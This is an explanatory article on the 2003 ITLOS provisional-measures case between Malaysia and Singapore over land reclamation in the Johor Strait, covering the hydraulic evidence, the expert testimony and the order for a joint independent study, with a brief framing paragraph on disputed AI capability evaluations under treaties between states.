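# Court-ordered independent expert studies in the Johor Strait land reclamation dispute

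## The strait, the reclamation works and interim orders under the law of the sea

The Johor Strait land reclamation dispute was a legal case between Malaysia and Singapore over two large projects that extended Singapore's land into the strait between the two countries. On 4 July 2003 Malaysia began arbitration under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). On 5 September it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, to halt the works until the arbitrators could decide. The judges heard both sides from 25 to 27 September and gave their order on 8 October, according to the ITLOS case page, *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor*. They let the works continue but told the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects. The group's unanimous report became the basis of a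 settlement in April 2005.

People who design agreements on artificial intelligence have a reason to study the case. Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. An agreement between states might contain a trigger, a level of capability that obliges the parties to halt or limit training once a model is found to have reached it. The state that hosts the model may have run the tests itself, and its rivals may distrust them, or run their own and get a different answer. Someone then has to settle what the model can do, and in the meantime training either continues or stops, to the disadvantage of one side or the other. Malaysia and Singapore were in much the same position over the physical effects of land reclamation in the Johor Strait.

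### The strait and the two projects

Singapore is an island state of about 680 square kilometres off the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. The Johor Strait separates it from Malaysia to the west, north and east. A causeway carries a road, a railway and water pipes across the middle of the strait. Two smaller Singaporean islands, Pulau Ubin and Pulau Tekong (*pulau* is Malay for island), lie east of the causeway. The Johor River, which flows entirely through Malaysia, reaches the sea just north of them, and a Malaysian naval training base at Pularek faces Tekong from the south-east. Elihu Lauterpacht, one of Malaysia's counsel, described the area to the judges on the first morning of the hearing. According to ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings*, he described mangroves that shelter prawns, crabs and fish, as well as shrimp farms, dockyards and jetties, all in an area where the river water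 mixes with seawater.

Singapore has reclaimed land for more than a century. In its written Response to Malaysia's request, Singapore (2003) put the gain over the previous thirty years at 100 square kilometres. The two disputed projects would add about half that area. The Tuas View Extension, off the western end of the main island, covered 1,908 hectares and was meant for industry. Contractors began work there in June 2000, for about S$4,000 million, and expected to finish by 2005. The eastern project, at Pulau Tekong and Pulau Ubin, was larger, at 3,310 hectares, and would take longer. Work started on 9 November 2000, and by September 2003 Singapore had awarded contracts worth S$1,758 million. Planners divided the eastern site into lettered areas, with Area D, south of Tekong, scheduled last, for around 2008.

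Malaysia had watched the earlier projects without protest. Its agent (the official who represents a state before the court), Ahmad Fuzi Abdul Razak, told the judges that the two new projects were different in kind. The earlier ones had stayed in shallow water along Singapore's shore, whereas the new ones extended into water up to 15 metres deep, where small boats had been sailing.

Estimates of the strait's remaining width near Pularek differed. Sharifah Mastura, a geomorphologist at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, gave the shortest distance from the naval base at Pularek to Singapore as 0.75 kilometres, down from 1.8 kilometres. Cheong Koon Hean, a senior official in Singapore's Ministry of National Development, gave 900 metres from the Pularek jetty to the edge of the works. Her evidence is in the verbatim record for 26 September, ITLOS's *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the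 Straits of Johor* (2003). She added that the shipping channel at Kuala Johor, north-west of Tekong, was still about 715 metres wide, more than the natural width of 600 metres between Pulau Ubin and the main island. Mastura and Cheong may have measured from different points. Mastura stressed how much the strait had narrowed, while Cheong stressed that ships could still get through.

### How the land was made, and what could be unmade

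Cheong explained to the judges how land is reclaimed in deep water, starting with the edge. Surveyors map the seabed and install tide gauges, current meters and silt meters. Soft marine clay makes a poor foundation for a wall, so dredgers dig a trench along the future shoreline and put the clay inside the site. Large barges then fill the trench with sand to within 8 metres of the surface, smaller barges raise the sand to within 2 metres, and a dredger pumps in the rest. This forms a sand embankment, or bund, that outlines the new land. Infilling follows behind it. The last step is the revetment, a sloping stone wall that keeps the sand from washing out and fixes the final edge.

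The contractors adapted the method to each site. At Tekong, they hung barricades of fine mesh in the water to catch silt. At Tuas, they first built a long north-south bund to cut off the currents, then made sheltered bays on both sides of it for the fill.

Singapore also used Area D to dump the large amounts of clay that dredging produces, which cannot be built on. To hold the clay in, contractors had driven an 8.2-kilometre wall of steel sheet piles into the seabed around the area. They would eventually fill the area with sand, pull out the piles and build a stone revetment in their place. Mah Bow Tan, the Minister for National Development, told journalists in October 2003 that the site also took soil from metro and sewer tunnels then under construction on the main island, according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Halting work at Area D would therefore also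 have affected building sites in the middle of the city.

The two governments more or less agreed on whether Singapore could reverse the first and last of these steps, but they disagreed about everything in between. Ahmad Fuzi told the court that the sheet piles could still come out, and Mah said that the revetment, once built, would signify that the reclamation was complete. Lauterpacht compared the works to a ratchet and said that nobody would ever remove the sand, which he put at an estimated 2,000 million tons. Mah maintained that Singapore could still reshape anything it had done so far. He gave the example of Chek Jawa, an area of mudflats on Pulau Ubin, where the government had deferred a planned reclamation after learning how rich the wildlife was. This example is weaker than it sounds, because Singapore had held back from filling the mudflats rather than removing land it had already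 made.

Singapore had a better argument, based on hydraulics. The effects that Malaysia feared, such as faster currents and shifting silt, followed from the final shape of the new coast, and by September 2003 physical structures already marked out practically all of that shape. Singapore therefore argued that a suspension would bring no significant benefit. This is persuasive as far as currents are concerned, since water responds much more to the outline of an obstacle than to what lies behind it. But it overlooks that if a later study found the outline harmful, somebody would have to move the edge, and every bargeload tipped behind the piles made that more expensive.

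### Why ITLOS could act before the arbitrators

UNCLOS makes dispute settlement compulsory for its parties and lets each state declare in advance which court it prefers. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore had made a choice, so article 287 sent the case to an Annex VII tribunal, a panel of five arbitrators that the parties assemble for a single dispute.

The arbitral panel is formed only after a state files its claim. Each side appoints one member, and the President of ITLOS names the other three if the parties cannot agree on them. In this case those appointments were due by 9 October 2003, three months after Malaysia's claim, and a new panel needs more time to settle its procedure before it can hear the case. In the meantime, Article 290, paragraph 5, allows ITLOS, which has a permanent bench, to prescribe provisional measures unless the parties agree on another court within two weeks. These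 are binding interim orders that protect rights or the marine environment until the final decision. ITLOS does not decide who is right in the dispute. Once the arbitrators are in place, they may modify, revoke or affirm these orders.

Before it prescribes interim measures, ITLOS must find that the future panel appears at first sight (*prima facie*) to have jurisdiction. Singapore disputed this under Article 283, which requires the parties to exchange views about a settlement before they litigate. It argued that no real negotiation had taken place before 4 July. Malaysia replied by citing the earlier ITLOS order in the *MOX Plant* case between Ireland and the United Kingdom, under which a state need not continue talks once it concludes that agreement is out of reach.

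Under paragraph 1 of the article, the measures must serve to preserve the respective rights of the parties or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Because these purposes are alternatives, a state can ask for protection of the sea itself, regardless of whose rights the damage affects.

Paragraph 5 also requires urgency, which the two governments interpreted differently. Singapore took it to mean that the measures must be necessary within the 19 days that remained before the last arbitrators took up their appointments. Lauterpacht replied for Malaysia that arbitrators can only "modify, revoke or affirm" measures that are still in force, so the measures must be able to outlast that date. He pointed to the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases, where ITLOS measures had stayed in force for nearly a year. Malaysia estimated that the works at Tekong were taking 0.8 hectares of sea a day. At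 that rate, they would take about 15 hectares in 19 days and nearly 300 in a year of arbitration.

Singapore also proposed tests that the article does not spell out: the harm should be irreversible, money should be unable to compensate for it, and the judges should weigh it against the cost of stopping the works. Lauterpacht replied that nobody can calculate the price of a lost mangrove or an eroded coast. He was willing to have the judges weigh harm against cost only if Singapore could first show that the harm to the sea was minimal.

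### The duties to cooperate, monitor and assess

Some of the rights Malaysia wanted to preserve were rights to information and a hearing. Article 192 obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment. Article 194 requires them to prevent pollution and to ensure that activities under their control do not cause pollution damage to other states. Article 1 defines pollution broadly enough to include substances that harm marine life or hinder fishing in an estuary. ITLOS minutes show that Lauterpacht started from this definition, since it brings silt within the treaty. Under article 204, states must monitor the effects of activities they permit or undertake, and under article 205 they must publish the results or pass them to international organisations. Under article 206, a state with "reasonable grounds for believing" that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant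 and harmful changes must assess the effects, as far as practicable, and communicate the results. Article 123 adds a weaker duty for states around an enclosed or semi-enclosed sea to cooperate and to try to coordinate how they protect it.

The difficulty is who decides whether "reasonable grounds" exist. Singapore argued that the treaty requires notice and consultation only for projects with a foreseeable risk of that kind. Its own studies had found no such risk, so it considered itself under no duty to notify or consult. Malaysia objected that this made the builder the judge of its own works, and that Singapore had studied almost nothing on the Malaysian side of the strait. Abdul Gani Patail, Malaysia's Attorney-General, complained that Singapore had refused to meet until Malaysia proved its concerns: "But if they were proven, what would there be to discuss?" Singapore denied setting such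 a condition and said it had only asked for details. Even on Singapore's account, though, the duty to consult depended on a scientific finding made by the state that wanted to build.

### Where a court gets its science

Each party ordinarily tests such a finding by bringing its own experts. Malaysia called Mastura and Roger Falconer, a professor of water management at Cardiff University. Mastura spoke first as a member of the Malaysian delegation and then, after a solemn declaration, answered questions as an expert. Michael Reisman, for Singapore, began by asking whether she was a consultant to her government. She said she was not, but that she did work for it. Experts of this kind know the file, and the other side can question them in open court. But the judges, who are lawyers, must still choose between rival specialists on tidal flow and sediment, each brought by one of the parties.

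Article 289 of UNCLOS, which IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions* reproduces, also lets a court hearing a scientific or technical dispute select at least two experts to sit with it without a vote. The court may do this at a party's request or on its own initiative, in consultation with the parties. The experts can help judges see which of two models rests on better assumptions, but the article does not give them the task of collecting data. If neither party has measured half of a strait, their advice will not supply the missing measurements. The attendance list for the Johor hearing names twenty-one judges and two judges *ad hoc*, one chosen by each state, but no such experts.

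A joint expert study differs from both arrangements because it produces new evidence. Experts accepted by both parties follow agreed terms of reference, which set out what they must study and how. Such a study takes months rather than days, and it depends on each state opening its waters and records. That access mattered a great deal in the Johor Strait, where Singapore had monitored only its own side. Its agent, Tommy Koh, pointed out that it could not lawfully do more without Malaysia's consent. In court he repeated an offer to monitor on the Malaysian side, and said Malaysia had never replied to it.

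By the time of the hearing, both governments were speaking favourably of a joint study. Ahmad Fuzi said that an initial joint assessment would take a few months, and Chan Sek Keong, Singapore's Attorney-General, told the judges that Singapore had proposed a joint study. They disagreed about the standstill, a limit on what a party may do while the facts are under study. Malaysia wanted dredging to stop while the experts worked, and Singapore wanted it to continue.

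## Competing studies before and at the hearing, January 2002 to September 2003

The two governments exchanged diplomatic notes for twenty months before they argued in court about a standstill. Malaysia repeatedly asked for a meeting and Singapore for evidence, but neither got what it wanted until Malaysia sued.

### The protests of 2002

Malaysia first protested on 28 January 2002, complaining that the works at Tuas extended into its territorial sea at Point 20, the tip of a thin triangle of water it had claimed on a 1979 map. Singapore had rejected that claim since 1980, and its contractors had filled in the spot about three months before the protest. Engineers could not have settled this part of the dispute because it was about where the border ran.

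On 2 April Malaysia reminded Singapore of the duty not to injure neighbouring states, but did not claim that any injury had happened. It first complained of physical harm on 30 April, writing that the works around Pulau Tekong and Pulau Ubin had already increased erosion and siltation, changed the pattern of floods, degraded marine habitats and weakened flushing, the tidal exchange that carries dirty water out to sea. It asked for an urgent meeting of senior officials. On 10 July it demanded that Singapore restore the area to its original state.

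Singapore asked for details on 11 April, 14 May and 28 August. Malaysia promised several times to send them, but sent nothing for more than a year. It had alleged serious damage while its engineers were still assessing the effects of the reclamation, so in the spring of 2002 it probably had little to send. Roger Falconer, its expert from Cardiff, thought the main hydraulic study had begun around January 2002, with a report due that August or September. The earliest of the four reports that Malaysia eventually produced is dated 16 August 2002.

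The delay after August is harder to excuse. Malaysia held the first report for more than ten months and the second for nearly as long before handing them over on 4 July 2003, together with its claim. Singapore emphasized this delay in its Response, but it applied the ten months to all four reports, although the other two date from April and May 2003.

Singapore had also withheld studies. It had commissioned a hydraulic model of the Tekong project as part of its planning, but gave Malaysia no reports until 17 July 2003, saying it had been waiting to learn which documents were relevant to Malaysia's concerns. Elihu Lauterpacht objected for Malaysia that nobody can respond to a case the other side has not presented in detail. Both complaints were fair. Malaysia could not specify its concerns without seeing the design, which Singapore would not explain until Malaysia had specified them.

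Each government told the judges that the other had blocked progress. Malaysia said Singapore had dismissed its complaints as "unsubstantiated and baseless" and refused every request for talks until the day of the lawsuit, when, as Attorney-General Abdul Gani Patail put it, "its diary fell open". Ahmad Fuzi, Malaysia's agent, credited the change of tone to the compulsory procedures of UNCLOS. Singapore said the lawsuit was the first detailed complaint it had received, so Malaysia had gone to arbitration without waiting for an answer. In his *Separate Opinion*, Judge Chandrasekhara Rao thought it would have been more prudent for Singapore to agree to meet, since the duty to cooperate weighs more heavily on states that share a semi-enclosed sea. He saw no bad faith in Malaysia's conclusion that talks had failed.

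### The four Malaysian reports

Delft Hydraulics, a Dutch institute, wrote the first report. Malaysia's Department of Irrigation and Drainage wrote the second, in three volumes. The third was Falconer's review of the department's modelling, and the fourth was an environmental impact assessment by UKM Pakarunding, a consultancy at the university where Sharifah Mastura taught.

The department's engineers produced most of the numbers, using a computer model from the Danish Hydraulic Institute (DHI). Such a model divides the strait into small cells and calculates the water level and current in each as the tide rises and falls. Engineers run it once with the old coastline and once with the new, and the difference is the predicted effect of the reclamation. Mastura read the main results to the judges, according to the minutes published by ITLOS.

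| Predicted change | East, around Pulau Tekong | West, around Tuas |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest current near Pularek | from 0.7 to 1.2 metres per second | not applicable |
| Tidal range | 10 per cent smaller (tides 0.1 to 0.2 metres lower) | no figure given |
| Tidal flushing | about 7 per cent more | 8 to 25 per cent less |
| Salinity | about 2 per cent higher at the mouth of the Johor River | 2 per cent lower |
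| Suspended sediment | about 20 per cent more on average | about 7.5 milligrams per litre more |
| Siltation | 10 to 20 centimetres a year north of Ubin and Tekong | an increase "from about 2.5 to 10 cm per year" |
| Erosion of the channel near Pularek | 10 to 50 centimetres a year | not applicable |

Most of these changes in the east happen because the new land leaves less room for the tide, so the water moves faster. Fast water scours the seabed, then drops the sediment where it slows down, behind a headland or in a wider stretch. Mastura said that the works at Tekong had narrowed the main shipping channel from 4.12 to 2.74 kilometres. Lauterpacht added that the sea around the site had shrunk by 45 per cent, from 170 square kilometres in 1968 to 94 in 2002. His figure is less useful than hers because the period also includes the building and enlargement of Changi airport, to which Malaysia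 had not objected.

Delft's engineers expected similar effects. They also foresaw eddies off Tekong that would trap pollutants and endanger slow ships, the loss of large areas of tidal habitat, and a further fall in oxygen levels that were already critical. As Singapore quickly pointed out, the engineers' warning that the strait would retain more pollution fits the department's figures for Tuas better than those for Tekong, where the department expected flushing to improve.

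There was less evidence about fisheries and jetties. The university's consultants listed fisheries, fish farms, mangroves and the berthing of ships among the things at risk in the east, and considered the stability of jetties a lesser concern. In the west, they were worried about corals and seagrass. Mastura told the judges that some of the poorest people in Malaysia lived along this coast, but did not estimate how many fish they might lose.

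On navigation, Malaysia's own consultants partly contradicted its case. Delft's engineers thought faster currents might trouble small vessels, but they judged the fairway at Kuala Johor still wide enough for two-way traffic by the largest ships that fit through the Panama Canal. They also reported that the head of the marine department at Johor Port had met no difficulties and expected none. The university's consultants thought the Tuas extension would make Malaysia's port at Tanjung Pelepas easier to reach. The only evidence Singapore could find of trouble at the Pularek jetty was a brief reference, in an annex to the Delft report, to a general complaint by the Malaysian navy.

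### Singapore's evidence and its objections

Singapore sent Malaysia four sets of papers with its note of 17 July 2003. Two days earlier, Haskoning, a Dutch engineering firm, had finished summary reports for Singapore on the two reclamation sites. Singapore's agencies had commissioned studies before work began and had monitored water quality, mangroves, silt, currents and waves since. Singapore reported that the measurements matched its predictions and that some effects were weaker than predicted. It gave these conclusions in its Response but put the figures in slides in an annex.

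The same Response argued that the Malaysian reports relied largely on desk studies and simulations and lacked a comprehensive set of field data to prove harm. It also argued that some of the predicted sedimentation was too slight to measure in practice, and that the department itself had called the erosion at Tanjung Piai, on the western side, "too small for concern". Nobody had separated the effects of Singapore's works from those of Malaysia's own. That was a serious gap because Malaysia was developing an industrial area of 1,910 hectares at Tanjung Langsat, just north of Tekong, and planned a port at Tanjung Pelepas that appeared to need about 2,100 hectares of reclaimed land. Singapore also quoted the admission in Malaysia's Statement of Claim that the reports "do not purport to be definitive".

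The objection to simulations is the weakest of these. Singapore had also used a hydraulic model to plan its works, and Falconer testified that every recent impact assessment he had worked on relied on such models. Engineers have to calculate the effect of a coastline that does not yet exist. The objection about causes is much stronger, because the department's model compared two coastlines and could not show how much of the silt in the water came from elsewhere.

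Singapore also argued that finishing the works would end one of the harms. The department had predicted that waves would reflect off the steel sheet piles at Area D towards the Malaysian shore. Singapore disputed the strength of these reflected waves, but said the sloping revetment to be built later would absorb them. If so, halting the works would have prolonged the problem.

Malaysia complained that Singapore had barely studied the Malaysian side, and Ahmad Fuzi added that Singapore had never even considered whether the works could affect Malaysia's rights. Falconer's evidence suggests that this was too strong. According to Falconer, Singapore's modellers had also predicted the eddies and the current between Tekong and Pularek, and their result for the current almost exactly matched the department's. A model of a shared channel calculates the water on both sides of the border, so Singapore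 had predictions for part of Malaysia's side. But it lacked measurements there, so it could not know whether the Malaysian shore was responding as its own side was. Singapore therefore claimed more than its monitoring showed when it stated that the works had caused no significant impact on Malaysia.

### The August talks and the proposal for a joint study

Officials finally met in Singapore on 13 and 14 August 2003. Malaysia attended without prejudice to its claim. Singapore explained both projects and showed its monitoring results, and each side questioned the other about its reports. Both noted the need to resolve their experts' differences. Singapore suggested that Malaysia host a second meeting and that the two governments consider setting up technical working groups to review the data.

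At the talks, Malaysia asked Singapore to halt the works around Tekong. Singapore refused, and according to Patail it would not even change the order of the works. Both sides still wrote favourably about the talks in the following week. Ahmad Fuzi wrote on 15 August that it was encouraging that both sides wanted an amicable solution. Tommy Koh, who led Singapore's delegation, replied on 21 August that the meeting had been "a good start to the process", and enclosed three more technical reports.

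On 22 August Malaysia made that halt a condition for further talks, writing that no meaningful negotiation was possible while Singapore hurried to finish the works. Singapore denied that it was speeding them up and accused Malaysia of breaking off negotiations. On 2 September Singapore declined to stop, but offered to consider a suspension if Malaysia presented compelling evidence of a specific and unlawful harm that stopping would avoid. Three days later Malaysia asked ITLOS for provisional measures.

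Both conditions were hard for the other side to accept. Malaysia wanted Singapore to stop work, its main request to the judges, before anyone had tested Malaysia's evidence, and Singapore estimated that stopping would cost tens of millions of dollars. Singapore's offer let Singapore decide when the evidence was compelling. Evidence from field measurements would also have come late. Falconer told the court that establishing the impact of a reclamation typically takes two or three years of such measurements, and Singapore planned to complete the first phase at Tekong by around 2005.

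Malaysia's conduct over the arbitration weakened its claim of urgency. The two governments had until 2 September to agree on the three remaining arbitrators, and Koh had raised the matter on 14 and 28 August. Malaysia proposed moving the whole case to ITLOS instead, and on 3 September it called the discussion of appointments premature. On 9 September Singapore, the defendant, asked the President of ITLOS to appoint the arbitrators.

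The joint study came out of the same exchange. In the note of 22 August, Malaysia proposed that the two governments jointly sponsor and pay for a study of long-term changes to the bed of the strait, by an international consulting firm acceptable to both. Singapore agreed on 2 September, with the terms of reference still to be settled. These dates, given in Chandrasekhara Rao's opinion, do not support Chan Sek Keong's statement in court that Singapore had proposed the study. He may have been thinking of the technical working groups suggested the week before. In those groups, though, each government's own specialists would have compared their data, whereas Malaysia wanted one outside firm to work for both governments.

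Malaysia and Singapore's agreement on the seabed is easy to understand, even though they disagreed about nearly everything else. As far as Falconer knew, neither country had studied the seabed's long-term future, so neither had a published result to defend. Such a study would also take a long time, and agreeing to it did not commit Singapore to stop work in the meantime.

### Mastura and Falconer under questioning

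When the experts answered questions in Hamburg on 25 September, Singapore's counsel concentrated on causes and timing. Michael Reisman began by reading Mastura a passage from her university's report, stating that some physical damage clearly came from Singapore's works but that the effects on marine life were harder to trace because activities on the Malaysian side contributed to them. Mastura stood by the passage and said, "I believe that is why we need the Impact Assessment."

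Reisman then read from a chapter that Mastura had published in 1992. In it she had written that silt polluted almost 90 per cent of Malaysia's rivers, which she linked to logging, mining and the clearing of forest for farms, and that erosion affected more than 1,300 of the country's 4,800 kilometres of coast. The reading was effective in the courtroom but limited as evidence, because the figures were more than a decade old and described the whole country. They made it plausible that the Johor River carried its own silt but did not show how much. Mastura also said that she had advised on most of the Malaysian government's reclamation projects and had not thought to ask whether the government had consulted Singapore about them.

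In his evidence, Falconer regarded Tekong as the bigger problem of the two sites and the movement of sediment off Pularek as the main danger. He said that if the current there rose from 0.7 to 1.2 metres per second, standard theories implied that it would move three times as much mud and fifteen times as much sand or silt. These figures fit a rule by which mud transport grows with the square of the current's speed and sand transport with its fifth power. The new speed is about 1.7 times the old one, and 1.7 squared is roughly 3, while 1.7 to the fifth power is roughly 15.

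Falconer called the department's forecast cautious because the department had assumed that the bed was all mud, although surveys had found sand over half the area. But formulas of this kind give the amount of sediment a current can carry, and the amount it actually carries also depends on how much loose material lies on the bed, which only a survey can establish.

On a visit in April 2003 he had also found mud lying on top of sand at what looked like a sandy beach, and thought that eddies off Tanjung Pengelih had in all probability put it there. A single visit could not rule out other causes without a record of the beach before the works.

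His comparison for the tides was less careful. He said the tidal range above Pularek would typically change by 20 centimetres, and compared this with the 30-centimetre rise in sea level over the coming century that arguably worried Europe. But 20 centimetres was the upper end of the department's forecast, and a smaller difference between high and low water is not the same as a rise in sea level.

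His most useful testimony was about remedies. He said engineers could use the existing models to test other shapes for the edge marked by the sheet piles and see which did least harm along the coast. He thought this would take about three months. The long-term changes to the seabed needed a much longer study, probably by an international organisation.

Vaughan Lowe, who cross-examined Falconer for Singapore, first established that the department had paid for the review. Falconer had seen two of the three volumes of the department's report, but not the one that held the data. He said that his task had been to judge the model and that he had seen everything he needed for that. This was reasonable as far as the model went, but it meant that Malaysia's independent reviewer could not vouch for the department's soundings and soil samples. Falconer also accepted that most of the impacts in the report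 were calculated rather than measured.

Then Lowe asked what would happen "by a week on Thursday", meaning 9 October, when the arbitrators were due. Falconer gave the example of tea leaves, which gather in the middle of a cup within seconds of stirring. He said the mud on the shore south of Tanjung Pengelih could increase quite significantly even in a short time, but he didn't say by how much. The question suited Singapore's narrow reading of urgency, but it was a poor test of the science, because an engineer can forecast how a seabed will adjust over years without being able to say what it will look like in two weeks.

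Cheong Koon Hean presented Singapore's technical case the next day, including figures for the remaining channels. Singapore also gave an assurance that the completed works would not change the existing widths. Malaysia had little reason to be reassured, because "existing" meant the widths in September 2003, after most of the outline was in place. Singapore listed Cheong among its advocates, while its coastal engineer, Kees d'Angremond of Delft University of Technology, was an adviser in its delegation. D'Angremond and Falconer later joined the Group of Experts.

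### What remained unknown

By the end of the hearing on 27 September, the two sides were closer on the movement of the water than their lawyers suggested. If Falconer was right about Singapore's models, both sides predicted the same jump in the current off Pularek. They disagreed about what that current would do, and neither had the evidence to prove its answer. Nobody had measured the bed and beaches on the Malaysian side before and after the works, or worked out how much of the silt came from Singapore's dredging and how much from Malaysian rivers and building sites. Claims about the effects on fish and mangroves rested on general knowledge of how such places respond to silt and salt. Malaysia had not answered Singapore's request in August for details of how ships were affected at Pularek.

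The study the governments had agreed on would cover only one of these gaps, the long-term shape of the seabed. It did not include Falconer's three-month test of other shapes for the edge of Area D, although that was the question that had to be settled before the revetment was built.

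## The order of 8 October 2003

On 27 September, the last morning of the hearing, Malaysia's agent, Ahmad Fuzi, asked for a wider study that would compare the planned shape of the Tekong reclamation with alternatives, especially for Area D. He described this as a repeat of the proposal of 22 August, although that proposal had covered only the seabed. The rest of his statement narrowed the dispute so much that Singapore asked for an hour to study it. Eleven days later, the judges based most of their Order on what the two agents had said that morning.

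### Concessions on the last morning

Ahmad Fuzi told the judges that Malaysia accepted the importance of land reclamation and "does not claim a veto" over Singapore's works. Three of Malaysia's four requests were procedural: full information, a chance to comment on it, and negotiations over any unresolved issues. Singapore had already promised all three, and Malaysia would be satisfied with those promises if the judges formally recorded them.

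He treated Malaysia's remaining request, for a halt, as a way to keep the outline that Singapore had chosen in 1999 from becoming a *fait accompli* before the arbitrators ruled. If Singapore undertook not to fill Area D until then, he said, Malaysia's concerns would be "significantly reduced". According to the published ITLOS minutes, James Crawford, one of Malaysia's counsel, had explained earlier that morning that Malaysia now knew Singapore would not begin the revetment before 2008, but did not know when the filling behind the sheet piles would start. Crawford could only guess from a photograph of a vessel at the site. Vaughan Lowe replied for Singapore that the vessel was a dredger that had been parked there for maintenance since 7 September.

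Ahmad Fuzi still read out the unchanged request for a complete suspension, including at Tuas. The judges therefore had to rule on a demand that Malaysia had just hinted it could do without.

Tommy Koh answered for Singapore after the adjournment. Crawford had earlier called Singapore "Mr No" in several languages, and Koh replied that it was "Mr Yes". He said Singapore would negotiate in good faith, share its information, hear Malaysia's comments and let the two sides' experts meet. It would also help commission and pay for a study by independent experts, on terms of reference still to be agreed, and take any mitigation measure needed to avoid damage to Malaysia. Koh read out the offer of 2 September to consider steps "including a suspension" if Malaysia produced compelling evidence, and told the judges he was emphasizing those words.

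On Area D, Malaysia had asked Singapore to stop filling, but Koh offered only that Singapore would take no irreversible action to construct the stone revetment until the joint study was complete, which he expected within a year. Singapore's counsel had told the judges the day before that it did not plan to build the revetment until about 2008, so the new promise covered a shorter period than the earlier one. But it did prevent Singapore from fixing the final edge of Area D before the experts had reported. Mah Bow Tan later explained that a promise to stop filling would have delayed both the reclamation and the tunnelling on the main island.

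Koh added that none of these agreements affected either country's right to continue reclaiming land. He then asked the judges to dismiss Malaysia's request and make Malaysia pay Singapore's costs.

The judges wrote the promises into the Order, and Chandrasekhara Rao reviewed them in his opinion. Paragraphs 76 to 78 cover information, comment and negotiation. Paragraph 80 notes Singapore's assurance that it was not speeding up the works. The later parts of the Order depend on the commitments in paragraphs 85 to 87 to consider suspending the works on compelling evidence, to take part in the study, and to postpone the revetment.

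### Jurisdiction and timing

Singapore had argued that ITLOS should not hear the case because Malaysia had sued before any real negotiation. The judges rejected this argument. According to the press summary, ITLOS's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), they held that Malaysia did not have to keep exchanging views once it had concluded that doing so could not yield a positive result. The August talks did not change that, because they took place after Malaysia had begun the arbitration, and Malaysia had expressly reserved its right to continue with it and to seek interim measures.

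Two judges wrote separately on this point alone. Ndiaye (2003), in *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Ndiaye*, argued that general international law does not require states to exhaust negotiations before they go to court. Such a duty exists only where a treaty imposes it, and the state that relies on the duty must prove that it exists. In his view, Singapore had not proved this. He added that the International Court of Justice had heard cases while the parties were still negotiating.

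Jesus (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Jesus*, agreed that the duty to exchange views is only a duty to discuss how to settle the dispute. He disagreed with his colleagues about article 281 of UNCLOS, which applies when states have already agreed on a way of settling their dispute. He thought both states must then accept that the chosen procedure has failed. If one state leaves early on its own judgment, the court may lack jurisdiction. Malaysia and Singapore had made no such agreement before the lawsuit, so his disagreement did not affect the result, but it would matter to states whose treaty obliged them to negotiate first.

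Singapore argued that the judges should consider only the days remaining before 9 October, when the arbitral panel would be complete. The judges found nothing in article 290 that confined their measures to that period. Chandrasekhara Rao agreed that an order could last beyond that period, but he still applied a strict test of urgency, under which serious harm had to be possible before the arbitrators had an occasion to deal with the matter. He expected them to meet soon after 9 October, so Malaysia could rely only on harm that might occur within a short time.

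### Why the judges refused measures at Tuas

In paragraphs 70 to 73, the judges declined to order anything specific for the western project, where Malaysia's main complaint was about Point 20. They found that Malaysia had shown neither urgency nor a risk of irreversible damage to its claimed rights during the arbitration. Singapore had a strong argument on the facts, because it had filled in Point 20 about 23 months earlier and most of the surrounding area was already substantially filled. A suspension would have been costly for Singapore and would not have restored the water to Malaysia.

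This ruling concerned interim relief and left ownership open. In *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Cot*, Cot agreed with the refusal and said that it did not prejudge the territorial claim. Tuas also did not drop out of the case entirely. When the judges later described what the experts should study, they wrote of "Singapore's land reclamation" without limiting it to the east.

### What made the eastern works urgent

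On the Tekong reclamation, the judges had to decide between two accounts of urgency. Elihu Lauterpacht, for Malaysia, had compared the strait to a tank of endangered fish, where removing one matters more when only three or four are left. He argued that so much water had already been lost that every further hectare was more serious. Lowe, for Singapore, answered with the *MOX Plant* case, in which Britain had been about to bring plutonium into a new plant. Malaysia, by contrast, could not name a single harm that would occur before the arbitrators decided, he said.

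The judges adopted neither account. They began their reasoning, in paragraph 95, by observing that Singapore had not assessed the effects of its works on waters under Malaysian jurisdiction. Crawford had insisted that Singapore would have produced an environmental impact assessment if it had one. Lowe replied that UNCLOS never uses that phrase and prescribes no particular form of assessment, so the absence of a document with that title proved nothing. He was right about the title, but the judges were concerned that Singapore's studies, whatever they were called, did not cover the effects on Malaysian waters. Malaysia could not easily have studied those effects by itself. Crawford said that Singapore had warned off Malaysian researchers whenever they approached the site by sea or air.

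In paragraph 96, the judges found only that it "cannot be excluded" that the works may have adverse effects on the marine environment. ITLOS left out "cannot be excluded" in its press summary, which makes the finding sound firmer than it was. The judges did not find that serious harm was likely, and they did not choose between Malaysia's forecasts and Singapore's.

Such a small possibility of harm could hardly justify stopping a project of this size, and the judges did not use it to do so. In paragraph 98 they instead found it urgent "to build on the commitments made to ensure prompt and effective cooperation". This was urgent, in effect, because the two governments had only just begun to cooperate and might stop. In paragraph 99 they added that "prudence and caution" required both countries to set up ways of exchanging information and assessing the effects of the works.

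Several of the judges raised an objection to this reasoning, that one might expect urgency under article 290 to mean a danger to the sea or to a state's rights. The best answer is that Malaysia's rights included rights to cooperation and assessment. An assessment that came after the final edge was in place would have been much less useful to Malaysia, even if the harm turned out to be mild.

### Paragraph 106, clause by clause

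The binding instructions are in paragraph 106, which the judges adopted unanimously. The main part orders both countries to start consultations "forthwith" for several purposes.

| Part of paragraph 106 | What the judges fixed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a)(i): main study | A group of independent experts, to determine the effects of the reclamation within one year and propose measures against any adverse ones | The terms of reference, and the number and choice of experts |
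| 1(a)(ii): interim report | A separate report on the filling of Area D | The date, beyond "as soon as possible" |
| 1(b): information | Regular exchange of information and assessment of risks | How often, and which data |
| 1(c): commitments and Area D | A duty to keep the recorded commitments and to consult on temporary measures at Area D | Whether to suspend, adjust or continue the filling |
| 2: conduct of the works | A ban on work that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment | Which work, if any, that covered |
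| 3: reports | A report from each country by 9 January 2004 | The arbitrators could decide otherwise |
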